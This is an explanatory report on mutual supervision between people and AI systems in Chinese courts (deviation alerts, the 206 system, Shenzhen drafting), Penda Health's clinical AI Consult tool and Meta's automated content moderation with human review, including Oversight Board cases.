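# How people and AI systems supervise each other in law, medicine and content moderation

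## What it means for people and AI systems to supervise each other

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make or draft many decisions that judges, doctors and content moderators used to make alone. They also check decisions that people still make. In some Chinese courts, software compares a judge's draft ruling with earlier rulings and sends a warning if the draft differs from them. In Nairobi, a network of clinics runs a language model (software that reads and writes text) in the background during each patient's visit, and the model interrupts the clinician when it finds a likely mistake. On Facebook and Instagram, the checking mostly goes the other way, with software removing posts and people reviewing some of its decisions.

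Supervision in these settings means seeing another's decisions, having some power to flag, block, correct or report them, and leaving a record of the check. Assistance only supplies information, which the decision-maker can ignore without consequence. The Diplomat (2019) described Chinese courts developing both. One system sent judges earlier judgments in similar cases to consult. Another warned a judge's superiors when a ruling differed significantly from such judgments, and prompted them to start a review of the judge. Both systems used the same database, but they differed in who received the information and what the recipient could do with it.

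A tool can also change from assisting people to supervising them. Penda Health, a Nairobi clinic network, introduced the first version of its AI Consult tool in February 2024. Clinicians had to click a button to get its comments, and they used it in about 60% of visits. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 to run on every visit, whether or not the clinician asked for advice, and to stop the clinician when it found a serious problem.

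Most research covers only people supervising AI systems, which it calls "human oversight". *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risks of using it. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to appoint someone and train them. It is useful when a doctor happens to notice a wrong output, but the organisation shouldn't rely on that.

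People use the looser phrase "human in the loop" for any arrangement in which a person must approve, or can change, an AI system's decision before it takes effect. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that this conflates two different jobs. A person can be a gate, whose approval the system needs before anything happens, or a switch, who can stop or change a process that otherwise runs by itself. If the person at a gate clicks "approve" on every case out of habit, the arrangement can satisfy a rule that requires a human even though nobody checks anything. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a study of tutors who review an AI system's answers to students, says that routine approval "supplies no oversight at all". That seems right about habitual approval, but gates may still be useful, since a doctor who has to sign each prescription may also read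 it.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) takes four conditions for an effective overseer from earlier work: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to see that something is wrong, self-control (which an exhausted person may lack) and the motivation to do the job properly. Overseers also need enough time. In the study's workshops, experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

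### The steps of an arrangement

Anyone who sets up supervision must decide which cases the supervisor sees, how it detects errors, what it may do about them, whether anyone must give reasons, and what consequences the supervised party faces.

An error goes uncorrected if nobody reviews the case, so it matters a good deal how cases are selected for review. The Yibin Intermediate Court, in China's Sichuan province, built a platform that screens incoming cases and flags four types to the court's leaders, including group disputes that may affect social stability and cases that may conflict with an earlier decision. Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, reconstructed how the platform works from official court reports. AI Consult covers every visit, and runs each time the clinician finishes typing in certain fields of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications.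 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has too many posts for people to review them all, so it ranks content to show reviewers the potentially most harmful posts first and lets software decide the ones it can analyse.

Detecting an error requires a standard, and the standard often only approximates what people care about. A deviation alert automatically warns that a draft ruling differs from rulings in similar cases, but a ruling can differ and still be right. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) reports that internal court authorities often decide which cases count as similar. AI Consult uses a summary of clinical guidelines and sample cases that show the model what level of warning each kind of gap deserves. On Meta's platforms, a model predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech (Meta, *How enforcement technology works*, 2022). Such predictions would be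 difficult even for a very good model because people disagree about the answer. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) found that volunteer moderators on Reddit, a network of forums, disagreed on one case in seven.

Powers to intervene vary widely. A court leader in Yibin chooses from a fixed list of actions on the platform: read the file, attend the hearing, ask for a report or replace the judge. The leader cannot rewrite a ruling, and if they disagree with it, they must send the case to a meeting of judges or to the adjudication committee, the court's senior decision-making body. AI Consult can only delay a clinician, who still makes the decision. It shows a green tick for no concern, a yellow bell that the clinician may open or ignore, or a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Meta's software can act without human involvement. One system makes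 the prediction, and a separate one deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a reviewer. Timing also limits these powers. Baum and Laux point out that someone who reads a system's logs once a week can change its later decisions but is too late to change the ones in the log.

Either the person or the AI system may have to give reasons. A Chinese judge whose draft sets off a deviation alert must justify the difference to the court's leaders before going ahead, and the Yibin platform records the leaders' reasons for accepting or rejecting a flagged case. At Penda, the software provides a rationale and a suggested action with each response, and the clinician only has to acknowledge a red one. Meta's reviewers make the "final call" on uncertain posts, and the software learns from their decisions, which it can do without being given reasons.

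Supervision also has consequences for the person or system being supervised. In Jiangxi province, higher courts may use data from a similar platform to evaluate judges and court leaders. Penda's clinicians seem to have learned from the warnings: the share of visits that first drew a red response fell from 45% to 35% over the study. The owner of an AI system can retrain or withdraw it. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to track every model continuously after release and adjust it quickly when accuracy slips.

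### Both directions in three fields

In all three fields, people supervise AI systems and AI systems supervise people, though the evidence that AI supervises content moderators is the least clear. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes a January 2025 Meta statement that language models now give "a second opinion on some content" before the company acts. It is unclear from the statement whether the first opinion comes from a person or from other software.

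| Field | AI checks people | People check AI |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Software warns when a judge's draft ruling departs from similar cases, as Luo describes | A judge weighs a software score of the risk of reoffending, in an example from Baum and Laux |
| Medicine | AI Consult responds to clinicians' notes in green, yellow or red, in the clinics that Korom and colleagues studied | A radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on a patient, in an example from Gaube and colleagues |
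| Content moderation | Language models give a second opinion before Meta acts, in the statement that Tech Policy Press quotes | People make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, according to Meta |

The same person often both supervises an AI system and is supervised by one. Chinese judges receive deviation alerts on their rulings, and some also receive whole judgments that software has drafted, from the facts to the verdict. Such drafting is still experimental, though Luo finds it growing rapidly, and judges in one Jiangsu court called the result "multiple-choice justice". A judge who thinks a draft is wrong has to rewrite it, and may also have to defend the new version to the court's leaders if it departs from similar cases. Accepting the draft avoids both tasks. Where a court uses both functions, the alerts can therefore discourage judges from correcting the software's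 drafts.

The radiologist in Gaube and colleagues' example uses the diagnostic software and is also the first person who could catch its errors. Baum and Laux suggest adding a second layer of people, further removed from individual cases, who look for patterns across many of them. Content moderators' decisions become training data for software that later decides without them, so the software can repeat their mistakes at scale. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, similarly says in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* that automation amplifies human error. Mutual checking also makes it hard to assign blame. Scholars speak of a responsibility gap when harm occurs and nobody can fairly be held responsible, and of a moral crumple zone when a person who had little control is blamed.

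### How checking goes wrong

An override is a person's decision to depart from an AI system's recommendation, alert or ruling. A clinician who acknowledges a warning about an antibiotic and prescribes the drug anyway has overridden it, as has a reviewer who restores a post that software deleted. An override can be correct or mistaken. If software is right in 95 cases out of 100 and a person overrides it in ten, at least five of those overrides are mistakes. A person who never overrides the software may have excellent software or may have stopped reading its output.

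Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's wrong output or to miss what the machine missed. The second kind of error gets less attention. A radiologist might reject every false mark that software puts on a scan and still miss a bleed that the software left unmarked.

Anchoring is the influence that the first number or answer a person sees has on their later judgment. It can affect people who believe they are thinking for themselves. A judge who would have chosen three years may settle on four after seeing a suggestion of six, and sincerely regard that as an independent view. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI and judging, cites a 2006 study in which Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack found that even irrelevant numbers, including the roll of a pair of dice, changed the sentences that legal experts chose.

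Deskilling, the loss of a person's own ability through reliance on a machine, takes longer. It is a particular threat to supervision because the supervisor needs that ability to notice errors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that automation leaves people with the harder part of the job and less practice at it. Baum and Laux add the subtler case of an intensive-care clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger comes from years of working with the warning software. The clinician can still disagree with an alert, but their judgment is no longer fully independent of the software.

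Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings, even correct ones, because too many are unhelpful. Penda encountered this problem while testing the tool. Acknowledging one red alert could make the tool run again and produce another pop-up, and engineers had to stop this from repeating. The tool also gave too many red alerts for incomplete patient histories until Penda set a more lenient threshold.

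Better software helps with this, but the base rate sets an arithmetical limit on precision. The base rate is the share of all cases that contain the error the checker is looking for, and precision is the share of flagged cases that the checker was right to flag. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports base rates from an audit of 188 debt collection cases in Los Angeles in which the court had granted default judgment (a ruling for the creditor when the debtor does not respond). The auditors found that 4% of the cases had major defects that should have prevented judgment entirely and 32% had errors that required amendment.

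Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of faulty cases that a checker flags, and *f* for the share of sound cases that it flags by mistake. Then:

precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

A hypothetical checker flags 90% of faulty cases and 10% of sound ones. If 4% of 1,000 cases are faulty, it flags 36 of the 40 faulty cases and 96 sound ones, so its precision (the share of flagged cases that are faulty) is 36/132, or about 27%. If 32% are faulty, the same checker flags 288 faulty cases and 68 sound ones, and its precision rises to 81%. A clerk who reviews the first set of flagged cases learns that nearly three in four warnings are false, and will be tempted to dismiss the correct ones too.

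### What each kind of evidence can show

Official and company documents show what an arrangement is supposed to do. Papagianneas says that his court reports cannot establish how judges behave under the platforms. Fieldwork records what judges and staff say happens in practice. Theory can identify when a second checker would reduce errors. A laboratory experiment can isolate the effect of AI advice because the researchers choose who sees it and usually know the right answer, but no real defendant or patient depends on the result.

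Field trials measure effects in real work, but their results can depend heavily on which outcome researchers measure. Physicians who reviewed Penda's written records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians with AI Consult. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the others, a difference that Korom and colleagues report as not statistically significant. Natural experiments use a change that wasn't made for research, such as a new rule that reaches some courts before others, and their reliability depends on how similar the groups are. Records of deployed systems count flags and overrides at full scale, though a reversal rate (the share of appealed or reviewed decisions that change) doesn't cover decisions that nobody appealed or picked for review. Legal cases show whom courts hold accountable in the disputes that reach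 them, and mock-jury studies show how ordinary people assign blame when researchers change one fact in an invented story.

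## Official documents and fieldwork on software that supervises judges in China

Until the mid-2010s, Chinese judges often could not issue a ruling until a court leader, such as the court's president or a division head, had approved the draft. According to Papagianneas, this case-approval system let leaders decide cases they had not heard and led to widespread corruption. Reforms that began in 2014 removed the leaders' power of approval over most cases. They also required leaders to record any intervention and made judges accountable for life for the quality of their rulings.

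Judges gained real autonomy and opportunities for corruption shrank, according to research that Papagianneas reviews. But rulings became less consistent, and leaders still had to supervise sensitive cases without clear instructions. Many held back because an intervention on the record could look like interference and end a career. Fan (2025), in *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑* ("The Operation and Institutional Logic of Trial Management"), sees this as part of a longer pattern in which courts respond to each transfer of power to judges with new ways of managing them. The latest, which courts have promoted since 2023, include a set of quality indicators and a "read-and-check" system in which leaders review rulings.

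Leaders also had far too many cases to read. Chinese courts accepted about 13 million cases in 2012 and 33 million in 2022, while the number of judges hardly grew, according to *论数字法院* ("On Digital Courts"; Jia, 2024). Jia Yu is president of the Shanghai High People's Court, which has built some of the most extensive supervision software in the country. Software could pick out the cases that needed a leader's attention and set in advance what the leader was allowed to do about them.

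### The Jiangxi and Yibin platforms

Before the high court of Jiangxi province built its platform, the staff who registered new cases were supposed to report sensitive ones to the court's leaders, but they did so unsystematically, and some cases reached the leaders too late. Now the software extracts the main data from each new case's digital file, compares them with other cases in its database and produces a risk assessment. It looks for what Chinese courts call the "Four Types": group disputes that may affect social stability, difficult cases with a significant impact on society, cases that may conflict with an earlier ruling by the same or a higher court, and cases in which someone has accused the judge of breaking the rules. When it finds one, it sends the case to a leader, who must choose a supervisory measure on the platform.

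The platform also covers routine work. It has 41 "integrity risk nodes", points in a case where it checks for procedural errors and sends a warning if it finds one. It puts overdue cases into a separate database and automatically starts supervision of them. If a judge has left out information that the software cannot fill in itself, it reminds the judge every day.

The platform's most unusual function lets lower-court judges respond when a higher court overturns their rulings or returns them for a new trial. It sends the judge a notice and a request for a reply. The judge can accept the decision or object to it, and the higher-court judge can then defend it. If they still disagree, a review committee of the high court takes up the case, and the platform permanently stores the committee members' opinions. Jiangxi officials admit that first-instance judges were reluctant to object, that second-instance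 judges were unhappy with those who did, and that some local courts hardly used the platform. These admissions are probably more reliable than the praise around them, because they appear in a report that presents the platform as a model for other courts.

Staff at the intermediate court in Yibin listed the features that make a criminal, civil or administrative case sensitive, such as a large number of litigants in a labour dispute. The court's software checks for these features with a decision tree, a classifier that works through a series of simple questions about each case. A decision tree is easy to inspect but will miss a kind of case that nobody thought to list, so the judge, a leader or the court's administrative staff can also start supervision by hand, with one click, at any stage. Leaders can turn down a judge's request for supervision, which stops judges from using it to avoid a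 difficult decision.

The Yibin platform records when a leader decides not to supervise a flagged case or fails to respond to it. It also alerts the court above to the most sensitive cases, and that court can take over the supervision. If a judge misses a deadline or breaks another procedural rule, the software can freeze the case. The judge then has to report to a leader, who reviews the problem and unfreezes the case.

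The Yibin platform supervises court leaders as well as judges. The court's 2017 rules forbid leaders to give oral instructions, and the platform records which measure they choose from its list, when they choose it and what results. Leaders who fail to supervise or who overstep the rules can face discipline. A measure from the list does not count as interference, which addresses the leaders' original fear of being accused of it. The rules and records should also protect judges from leaders who want a particular outcome for private reasons.

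However, the record covers only what happens on the platform, so it misses interventions made in private conversation. Papagianneas cites research in which court leaders avoided registering their interventions, lawful or not. They could do so because they had a lot of influence over judges' careers, and because a recorded intervention could lead to an investigation of everyone involved.

Judges also can't see who is looking at their files. Fan (2024), in *被敞视的法官* ("The Judge under Panoptic View"), compares digital supervision to the panopticon, the prison that Jeremy Bentham designed so that a guard in a central tower could see every prisoner without being seen. Courts speak of "silent" management, in which the system does not intervene as long as the judge follows the rules. Fan argues that this silence still puts pressure on judges, who know that a supervisor could be watching at any moment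 and that the record will last. Shanghai's system has 23 warning points of one kind alone, and Taizhou's has 60 risk indicators with red, yellow and blue warnings. Fan and Papagianneas describe different parts of the same arrangement, in which the platforms make court leaders visible to higher courts but not to the judges below them.

### Similar cases and deviation alerts

The Four Types cover a small share of cases. To make ordinary rulings more consistent, the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, set out in June 2020 when judges must search for similar earlier cases and take them into account (China Justice Observer, 2020). Judges have to search when, for example, the rules for a case are unclear, they plan to submit it to the adjudication committee, or a court leader tells them to. The court extended the requirement in November 2021, according to China Justice Observer's *SPC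 Further Regulates Similar Case Retrieval System*. Many judges no longer need to search themselves. Fan reports that by the end of 2021, 3,256 courts had software that automatically sent judges similar cases.

Jiangsu province was an early adopter of deviation alerts, which use software to check judges' sentences. Southeast University's *The Achievements of Big Data Base in Law School have been Voted* reports that a warning system its law school developed with the Jiangsu High People's Court won an award in July 2018, when many local courts in the province already used it. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025), the Jiangsu court's platform reads the case file, predicts a sentence and compares it with the judge's. It issues a warning if the resulting "deviance ratio" exceeds a fixed threshold.

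A simple ratio of this kind would be:

*d* = |*s* − *p*| / *p*

Here *s* is the judge's sentence and *p* is the predicted one. If the software predicts 24 months and the judge chooses 36, the ratio *d* is 0.5, and a court with a threshold of 0.3 would send an alert. The ratio would be the same whether the judge had been too harsh or had learned something at the hearing that the software could not find in the file.

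Zhou (2020), in *刑事案件“同案同判”的理性审视* ("A Rational Examination of 'Same Judgment for the Same Case' in Criminal Cases"), argues that no two cases are truly the same, so some differences between sentences are reasonable, and a judge may need them to do justice in a particular case. On this view, courts should worry only about sentences that are out of proportion to the crime. A deviation alert can't distinguish those from reasonable differences. Luo finds that having to justify each departure to the court's leaders creates a presumption against independent reasoning, which makes this limitation more serious. Some judges start from the outcome that the software recommends and then look for precedents to support it. One provincial high court described the change as a move "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

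Judges who used early case-matching systems complained that the cases they received were not similar enough to be useful, according to The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?*. Experienced judges saw little need for the software, while new judges were glad to learn from it. Five years later, Xiao, Ji and Niu (2024), who work at a Shanghai district court, still found problems with the data, the algorithms and the way judges cite the results in *从经验理性到数字理性* ("From Empirical Rationality to Digital Rationality"). They recommend a better case database, a better search model and more deviation alerts. That order seems sensible, because an alert based on poor matches leads the judge to explain a difference from cases that were never comparable.

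Evidence about how judges react is limited. Luo's account combines documents with fieldwork, and The Diplomat's rests on conversations with some users. Such accounts can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Judges may also describe their own habits inaccurately. *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process* (2023) cites earlier research in which most Chinese judges said that prior cases played only a marginal role in their decisions, although some relied on them heavily.

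### Accountability for life

A judge who disagrees with an alert has to consider the consequences that may follow years later. Fan explains that judges bear the heaviest responsibility if they break the law deliberately, or through gross negligence with serious consequences. Lesser errors, such as a wrong citation or a procedural slip, count as flaws in quality, and even a misspelt name can be one. Courts look for violations and flaws by reviewing closed cases, especially those that a higher court has changed or sent back. The reviewers are usually colleagues who work from the file, and the judge can submit an explanation. Senior judges of the same court then confirm a grade, which ranges from no error through various flaws to serious error. A judge who gets a bad grade loses points, and with them part of the annual bonus or a chance of promotion.

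When a higher court overturns a ruling, reviewers can decide that the original judge made no mistake and only read the law differently. This protection matters because competent judges often disagree, but it also makes judges depend on the goodwill of senior colleagues, who may be the same people who receive the deviation alerts.

The combination makes it safer to conform. A judge whose ruling is later questioned can point to the similar cases it followed, while a judge who departed from them has only the reasons they gave at the time. Fan concludes that the best strategy for a self-interested judge is to limit their own discretion and satisfy the formal standards, which saves time and reduces the risk of blame. The resulting uniformity comes from the judges' working conditions and is weak evidence that they understand the law in the same way, though it may look like consistent application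 of the law.

Alerts could plausibly protect independent judges where leaders accept good explanations, because a judge who explains a departure before issuing the ruling has a record of having considered the matter carefully. Neither Luo nor the official reports that Papagianneas examined give a figure for how often leaders accept such explanations.

### Attempts to measure deviation

There seems to be no published quantitative study, in Chinese or English, of how deviation alerts affect rulings. Such a study would need to compare courts before and after they introduced alerts and check whether the sentences that changed were the unjustified ones. Existing work covers parts of the problem.

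In *量刑自由裁量权的边界* ("The Boundaries of Sentencing Discretion"), Wu Yuhao (2021) analysed nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments for theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences, and found that the identity of the judge explained between 5% and 11% of the differences in sentences. Most judges stayed close to the collective average. A small number departed from it markedly, and even fewer did so for several offences. Wu recommends that courts concentrate on these judges and respect the discretion of the rest.

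That policy differs considerably from sending an alert on every unusual draft. If most judges are close to the average, many alerts will probably concern ordinary judges with unusual cases. Comparing judges across hundreds of rulings is a better way to find an unusual judge, because differences between cases tend to average out if the court assigns them roughly at random.

Other researchers have tried to find deviant sentences directly. *人工智能辅助法官决策研究* ("Research on AI-Assisted Judicial Decision-Making") used 460,486 published records and a neural network to predict sentences, then looked for rulings far from those predictions. The offences most prone to deviation included misappropriation of funds and harbouring criminals. Legal experts analysed two of the flagged cases to check whether they were real anomalies. Two cases can illustrate the method but are far too few to estimate how often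 its warnings are correct, which a judge who receives them would most want to know.

The most rigorous evidence that digital observation changes judges' behaviour comes from a different reform, which required Chinese courts to broadcast trials live on a central website. Chen and Yang (2025) studied 6 million civil judgments from 2014 to 2018, a period in which courts had to start doing this. Courts introduced broadcasting at different times and to different extents, so the researchers could compare changes in courts that broadcast more with changes in courts that broadcast less. Women were less likely to win than men, but the gap narrowed as broadcasting increased. The text of the judgments suggested that judges were also paying more attention and making more effort.

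So observation can improve judging. But the public watching a broadcast doesn't decide the judge's bonus, and a broadcast doesn't come with a recommended answer. A judge who wants to look good on camera has a reason to listen to both sides, but could avoid a deviation alert without listening to anyone, by choosing a typical sentence.

### Shanghai's 206 system

The 206 system, which the Shanghai High People's Court developed with the technology company iFlyTek, covers criminal cases from detention to sentencing. More than 400 officials from the courts, the prosecution service and the police advised about 300 iFlyTek employees on the legal standards the system should apply, according to the Oxford Institute. It was first intended to prevent wrongful convictions by checking that each case file contained the required evidence. A Shanghai police officer claimed in 2019 that the system made it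 impossible to fabricate or omit evidence. The claim about omission is more believable than the one about fabrication, because software can detect a missing witness statement much more easily than it can detect that a witness lied.

The system also recommends similar cases and predicts sentences from more than 50 variables, such as whether the suspect has a job and whether the victim has forgiven them. In *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, Wu and Lin studied the system using data from Shanghai's prosecution service. Cases took 23% less time with the system. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with its help, compared with 65.6% of those made without it.

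The second result may have causes other than better sentencing recommendations. Prosecutors may have used the system more in straightforward cases, where judges would have agreed with them anyway. Judges can also use the system, so a judge may have accepted a recommendation after seeing the same prediction as the prosecutor. When a defendant pleads guilty, Chinese law generally requires courts to accept the prosecution's recommendation, so acceptance partly measures deference. Even if the system caused the whole increase in acceptance, it may have done so by moving recommendations towards the typical sentence, which judges would accept more readily whether or not it suited the defendant.

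Wu and Lin's fieldwork gives reasons to take this last possibility seriously. Prosecutors who saw the system's number before choosing their own found it very hard to depart from it, even when the facts might have justified a different one. This anchoring also affects defendants. In 87% of Chinese criminal cases, defendants plead guilty in return for leniency, and prosecutors may show them the prediction during negotiations. A defendant who hears that the AI system predicts three to five years, and that a guilty plea will secure the lower end, has little basis for questioning the range.

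Defence lawyers have no access to the 206 system and often don't know that the prosecutor has used it. Companies treat the algorithms as trade secrets, so outsiders can't examine why the system produced a particular number. This removes a check that courts normally rely on, because the defence has the strongest motive to find an error that makes a sentence too long.

The system also gives people a way to avoid blame. If a sentence is wrong, the prosecutor can blame the software, the judge can blame the prosecutor, and the developer can blame the officials who advised on the system. The Supreme People's Court says only the judge is responsible, but that doesn't stop people from making excuses. Wu and Lin suggest that judges should form an initial opinion before they consult the system, and that the defence should be able to use it too. Both changes would cost little compared with building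 the system.

### Consistency, corruption and the French ban

Critics sometimes give the official argument for this software too little credit. If two defendants did the same thing in similar circumstances and one receives twice the sentence because of the judge, that defendant has a reasonable complaint. China Justice Observer summarises an article in which senior judges of the Supreme People's Court blamed such differences on uneven judicial ability and interference by local authorities, and said the differences damaged the courts' credibility. A judge under pressure from a local official may even welcome a system that makes unusual rulings easy to notice.

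Corruption is another good reason for supervision, because it is often invisible in a single case. According to Jia, Shanghai's software found that the clients of certain legal representatives received suspended sentences far more often than normal. The system now monitors these representatives and alerts court leaders, who must review the representatives' cases within a set period. A high rate is a reasonable ground for a closer look, though it doesn't prove bribery, since a representative may be skilled or take on minor cases. Another model found 923 suspicious lawsuits in which people appeared to have forged car sale agreements to collect the proceeds when courts auctioned the licence plates of defunct companies.

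Many of Shanghai's other checks concern facts with a definite answer. The software warns a judge if another court has already ordered compensation for the same loss, or if a debtor who has paid is still under spending restrictions. These checks avoid most of the objections to deviation alerts, because telling a judge that a debt has been paid doesn't interfere with the judge's independence. By June 2024, Shanghai's courts had built 1,390 models and embedded more than 320 in their case systems. Judges propose the problems and help build the models, and they now check and answer the warnings as part of their daily work. We can't tell from the number of models how many of the warnings are correct, or how much time judges spend on incorrect ones.

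Chinese courts also seem to expect software to do more than check for errors. According to *Smart courts, smart justice?*, a dissertation on the reforms, they rest mainly on the belief that automation will turn the administration of justice into a real science and so make it fairer and more efficient. Someone who believes this will tend to see a departure from the predicted sentence as an error, whereas Zhou would see it as a judgment that may or may not be reasonable.

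France, by contrast, passed a justice reform law in March 2019 that forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. Offenders face up to five years in prison. France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban, reasoning that profiling judges could expose them to pressure and encourage litigants to seek out favourable courts. The law mainly affects companies and researchers who work with published judgments. French judges can still be disciplined, and their rulings can still be appealed.

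The ban protects judges from one kind of pressure, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to prove that a French judge is much harsher than their colleagues towards one group of defendants. A study like Wu Yuhao's, which identifies judges who are persistently out of line, would be hard to carry out lawfully in France with judges' names. China gives comparisons of judges to their superiors, who can use them to correct bias and also to enforce conformity. Neither country has chosen to let independent reviewers compare judges without giving the results to people who control the judges' careers.

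### Checking drafts in Shenzhen

Shanghai's digital court began in 2023 with software that supervises judges. The Shanghai High People's Court's *上海“数字法院”（二期）*, a procurement document for the project's second phase, adds software that helps judges handle their cases. Many judges wanted this help from the start, and when The Diplomat asked about their needs, they put the automatic drafting of judgments first. Automatic drafting also reverses the direction of supervision, because the judge has to check the AI system's draft.

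Shenzhen has gone furthest with this. In 2024, its intermediate court built a system on large language models that now covers 85 procedures, from filing cases to preparing documents. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports, using the court's figures, that judges in the city handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before and 261 more than the average in Guangdong province. Dozens of other cities will introduce the system.

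A judge who works 250 eight-hour days a year has 2,000 hours. That is roughly four hours per case with 495 cases, and about two hours and 40 minutes with 744. The judge now has about 80 minutes less per case to read the file, hear the parties, do any checking and finish the ruling.

Judges might still check drafts carefully if the software saves them more than those 80 minutes. The Oxford Institute reports that a drafting system in Hainan province reduced the time for written judgments by 70%. If a Shenzhen judge used to spend two hours writing a ruling and saved the same proportion, the software would free 84 minutes per case, and the additional cases would take up nearly all of that time. The real figures will vary a great deal, because assistants do some of the work and a simple credit card debt case takes much less time than a contested contract. Some of the increase in cases may also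 have causes other than AI. But if a court uses all the time it saves to handle more cases, its judges will have none of that time left to check the software.

Checking a draft properly also takes longer than reading it, because a fluent, well-organised draft can still omit a piece of evidence, and the judge will notice only by going back to the file. In *China’s court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, Chen quotes a Chinese law professor who warned of "the erosion of judicial power by technology companies and capital". If judges have no time to go back to the file, this erosion could happen without anyone intending it.

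Deviation alerts are unlikely to catch what a hurried judge misses in a software-written draft. The alerts flag rulings that differ from past judgments, but if the drafting software has learned from past judgments, its drafts will tend to resemble them. A draft that gives a typical sentence to a defendant with an unusual case would pass without a warning.

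## Law and company documents on human review of automated content moderation

A judge in Shenzhen sees every draft ruling that the software writes. On Facebook and Instagram, by contrast, software makes most moderation decisions, and a person sees one only if it is referred for human review.

### From a score to a decision

Moderation usually begins with a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a post is to break a particular rule. According to the Oversight Board, Meta's classifiers also consider how severe the violation would be and how widely the post is spreading. The company sets score thresholds, and software removes posts that score very high, leaves up those that score low, and queues some of those in between for human review.

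The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that leaving up a post that breaks the rules does harm *L*, and that removing an innocent one does harm *R*. If *p* is the probability that the post breaks the rules, removing it does less expected harm than leaving it up when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*R*, or:

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *L*)

A company that considers a wrongful removal four times as bad as a missed violation should remove a post only if it is at least 80% sure the post breaks its rules. If it considers them equally bad, 50% is enough. A company may never write this comparison down, but any threshold it chooses implies one.

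Soon after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered its thresholds for removing content from Israel and Gaza under four policies, including those on hate speech and graphic violence. Its software then missed fewer violations but also removed many posts that broke no rule. It removed one of these, a video of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, because of a classifier score and then rejected the user's appeal, and no person reviewed the video either time. Someone at Meta had chosen the threshold that led to the removal, but without seeing the video.

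### The speech in Pakistan's parliament

In May 2023, days after the arrest of Pakistan's former prime minister Imran Khan set off violent protests, a small Urdu-language news outlet posted a ten-minute video of a politician's speech to parliament. According to Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), the politician said conditions would not improve until "50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges, 50 bureaucrats are hanged". He compared this to an ancient Egyptian custom of sacrificing people to stop the Nile from flooding, and counted himself among the guilty.

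According to the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), Meta's software flagged a video as a possible violation 45 times between June and September. Each flag created a report for review, but front-line reviewers looked at only two of the reports. If similar software scans the same video repeatedly, it will tend to make the same mistake each time, so the later flags add very little evidence against the post beyond the first.

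The first reviewer found no violation, but the second decided that the post broke Meta's rule against violence and incitement. The rule prohibited calls for killing, except when people shared them to raise awareness, as a news outlet might. At the time, this exception appeared only in Meta's internal guidance, so the outlet couldn't have read it.

Finding out why two reviewers disagree is hard. In an earlier case, Meta told the Oversight Board that it could not explain why two people had wrongly removed a news report, because moderators had to classify the violation but not record their reasons. Chinese judges, by contrast, must explain in writing when they depart from similar cases.

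The Pakistani outlet's account was in cross-check, a Meta programme that gives some accounts an extra review, so the video stayed up until that review was complete. If a user outside the programme had shared the same video, Meta would probably have removed it after the second reviewer's decision, and the user would have had to appeal.

Meta's policy and subject-matter experts then considered the whole speech, the caption and the news outlet's record, and decided that the post broke no rule. They reasoned that the outlet was informing people about the speech, and that the speech itself was exaggeration. Meta told the Board that front-line reviewers have difficulty distinguishing real threats from heated rhetoric, and that only the experts had judged the speech to be exaggeration.

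Because the case set free expression against safety, Meta also referred it to the Board. The Board consulted experts on Pakistan's language and politics and agreed with the company in April 2024, almost eleven months after the outlet posted the video and two months after Pakistan's election. The delay did little damage only because the video had stayed up. If Meta had removed it, a decision in the outlet's favor would have come too late for the election.

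### How one label spreads

Reviewers' decisions also become training data, so the two opposite labels on this video could have given the software conflicting examples. Retraining takes time, but a reviewer's mistake can spread faster through Meta's Media Matching Service banks, which are collections of images and videos the company has already made a decision on. When someone posts a match, software automatically applies the earlier decision.

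A reviewer once wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to one of these banks, and software then removed the cartoon wherever it appeared. According to the Oversight Board, 215 users appealed and 98% of them succeeded. Reviewers reversed these removals one at a time, but Meta did not take the cartoon out of the bank until the Board took up the case.

Banks can also fail when nobody adds an image. Meta added a sexualised AI-generated image of an American public figure to its bank because the press had reported on it. The press had not covered a similar image of an Indian public figure, and Meta added that one only after the Board asked. Private individuals can rarely count on press coverage, so they may have to find and report each copy themselves.

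### What people can catch at each stage

A person who reviews a post before the company acts can keep a wrong decision from doing harm, but sees only the posts that the software sends. In Brazil, a classifier removed an Instagram picture about breast cancer symptoms because it showed nipples, although the words "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top in Portuguese. Meta then improved the software's ability to recognise such text. In one 30-day period in 2023, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that software would previously have removed.

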